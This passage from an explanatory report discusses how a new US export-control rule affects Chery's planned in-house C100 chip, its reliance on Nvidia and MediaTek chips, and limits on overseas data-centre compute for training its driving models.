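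The new rule weakens the argument that an in-house chip makes supply more secure. Nvidia and MediaTek are approved designers, so TSMC can keep making their chips, and Chery can buy them as long as the US allows their export to China. An order for the C100 would need a licence first. Horizon and XHEART are Chinese companies and face the same obstacle as Chery if they have their chips made abroad. For now, Chery may find it easier to buy American and Taiwanese chips than to obtain one of its own.

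The rule also affects training. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a US licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. That equals about 2,400 Nvidia A100 chips. Chery and Nvidia have not said where Chery will train its driving models or how much computing power it will use, so it is unclear whether the limit affects their partnership.

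The Bureau of Industry and Security is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule. The other Ziwei chips are much less exposed because the S1500 is a power switch, not a logic chip, and Chery could have the M series made with older processes that the presumption does not cover.
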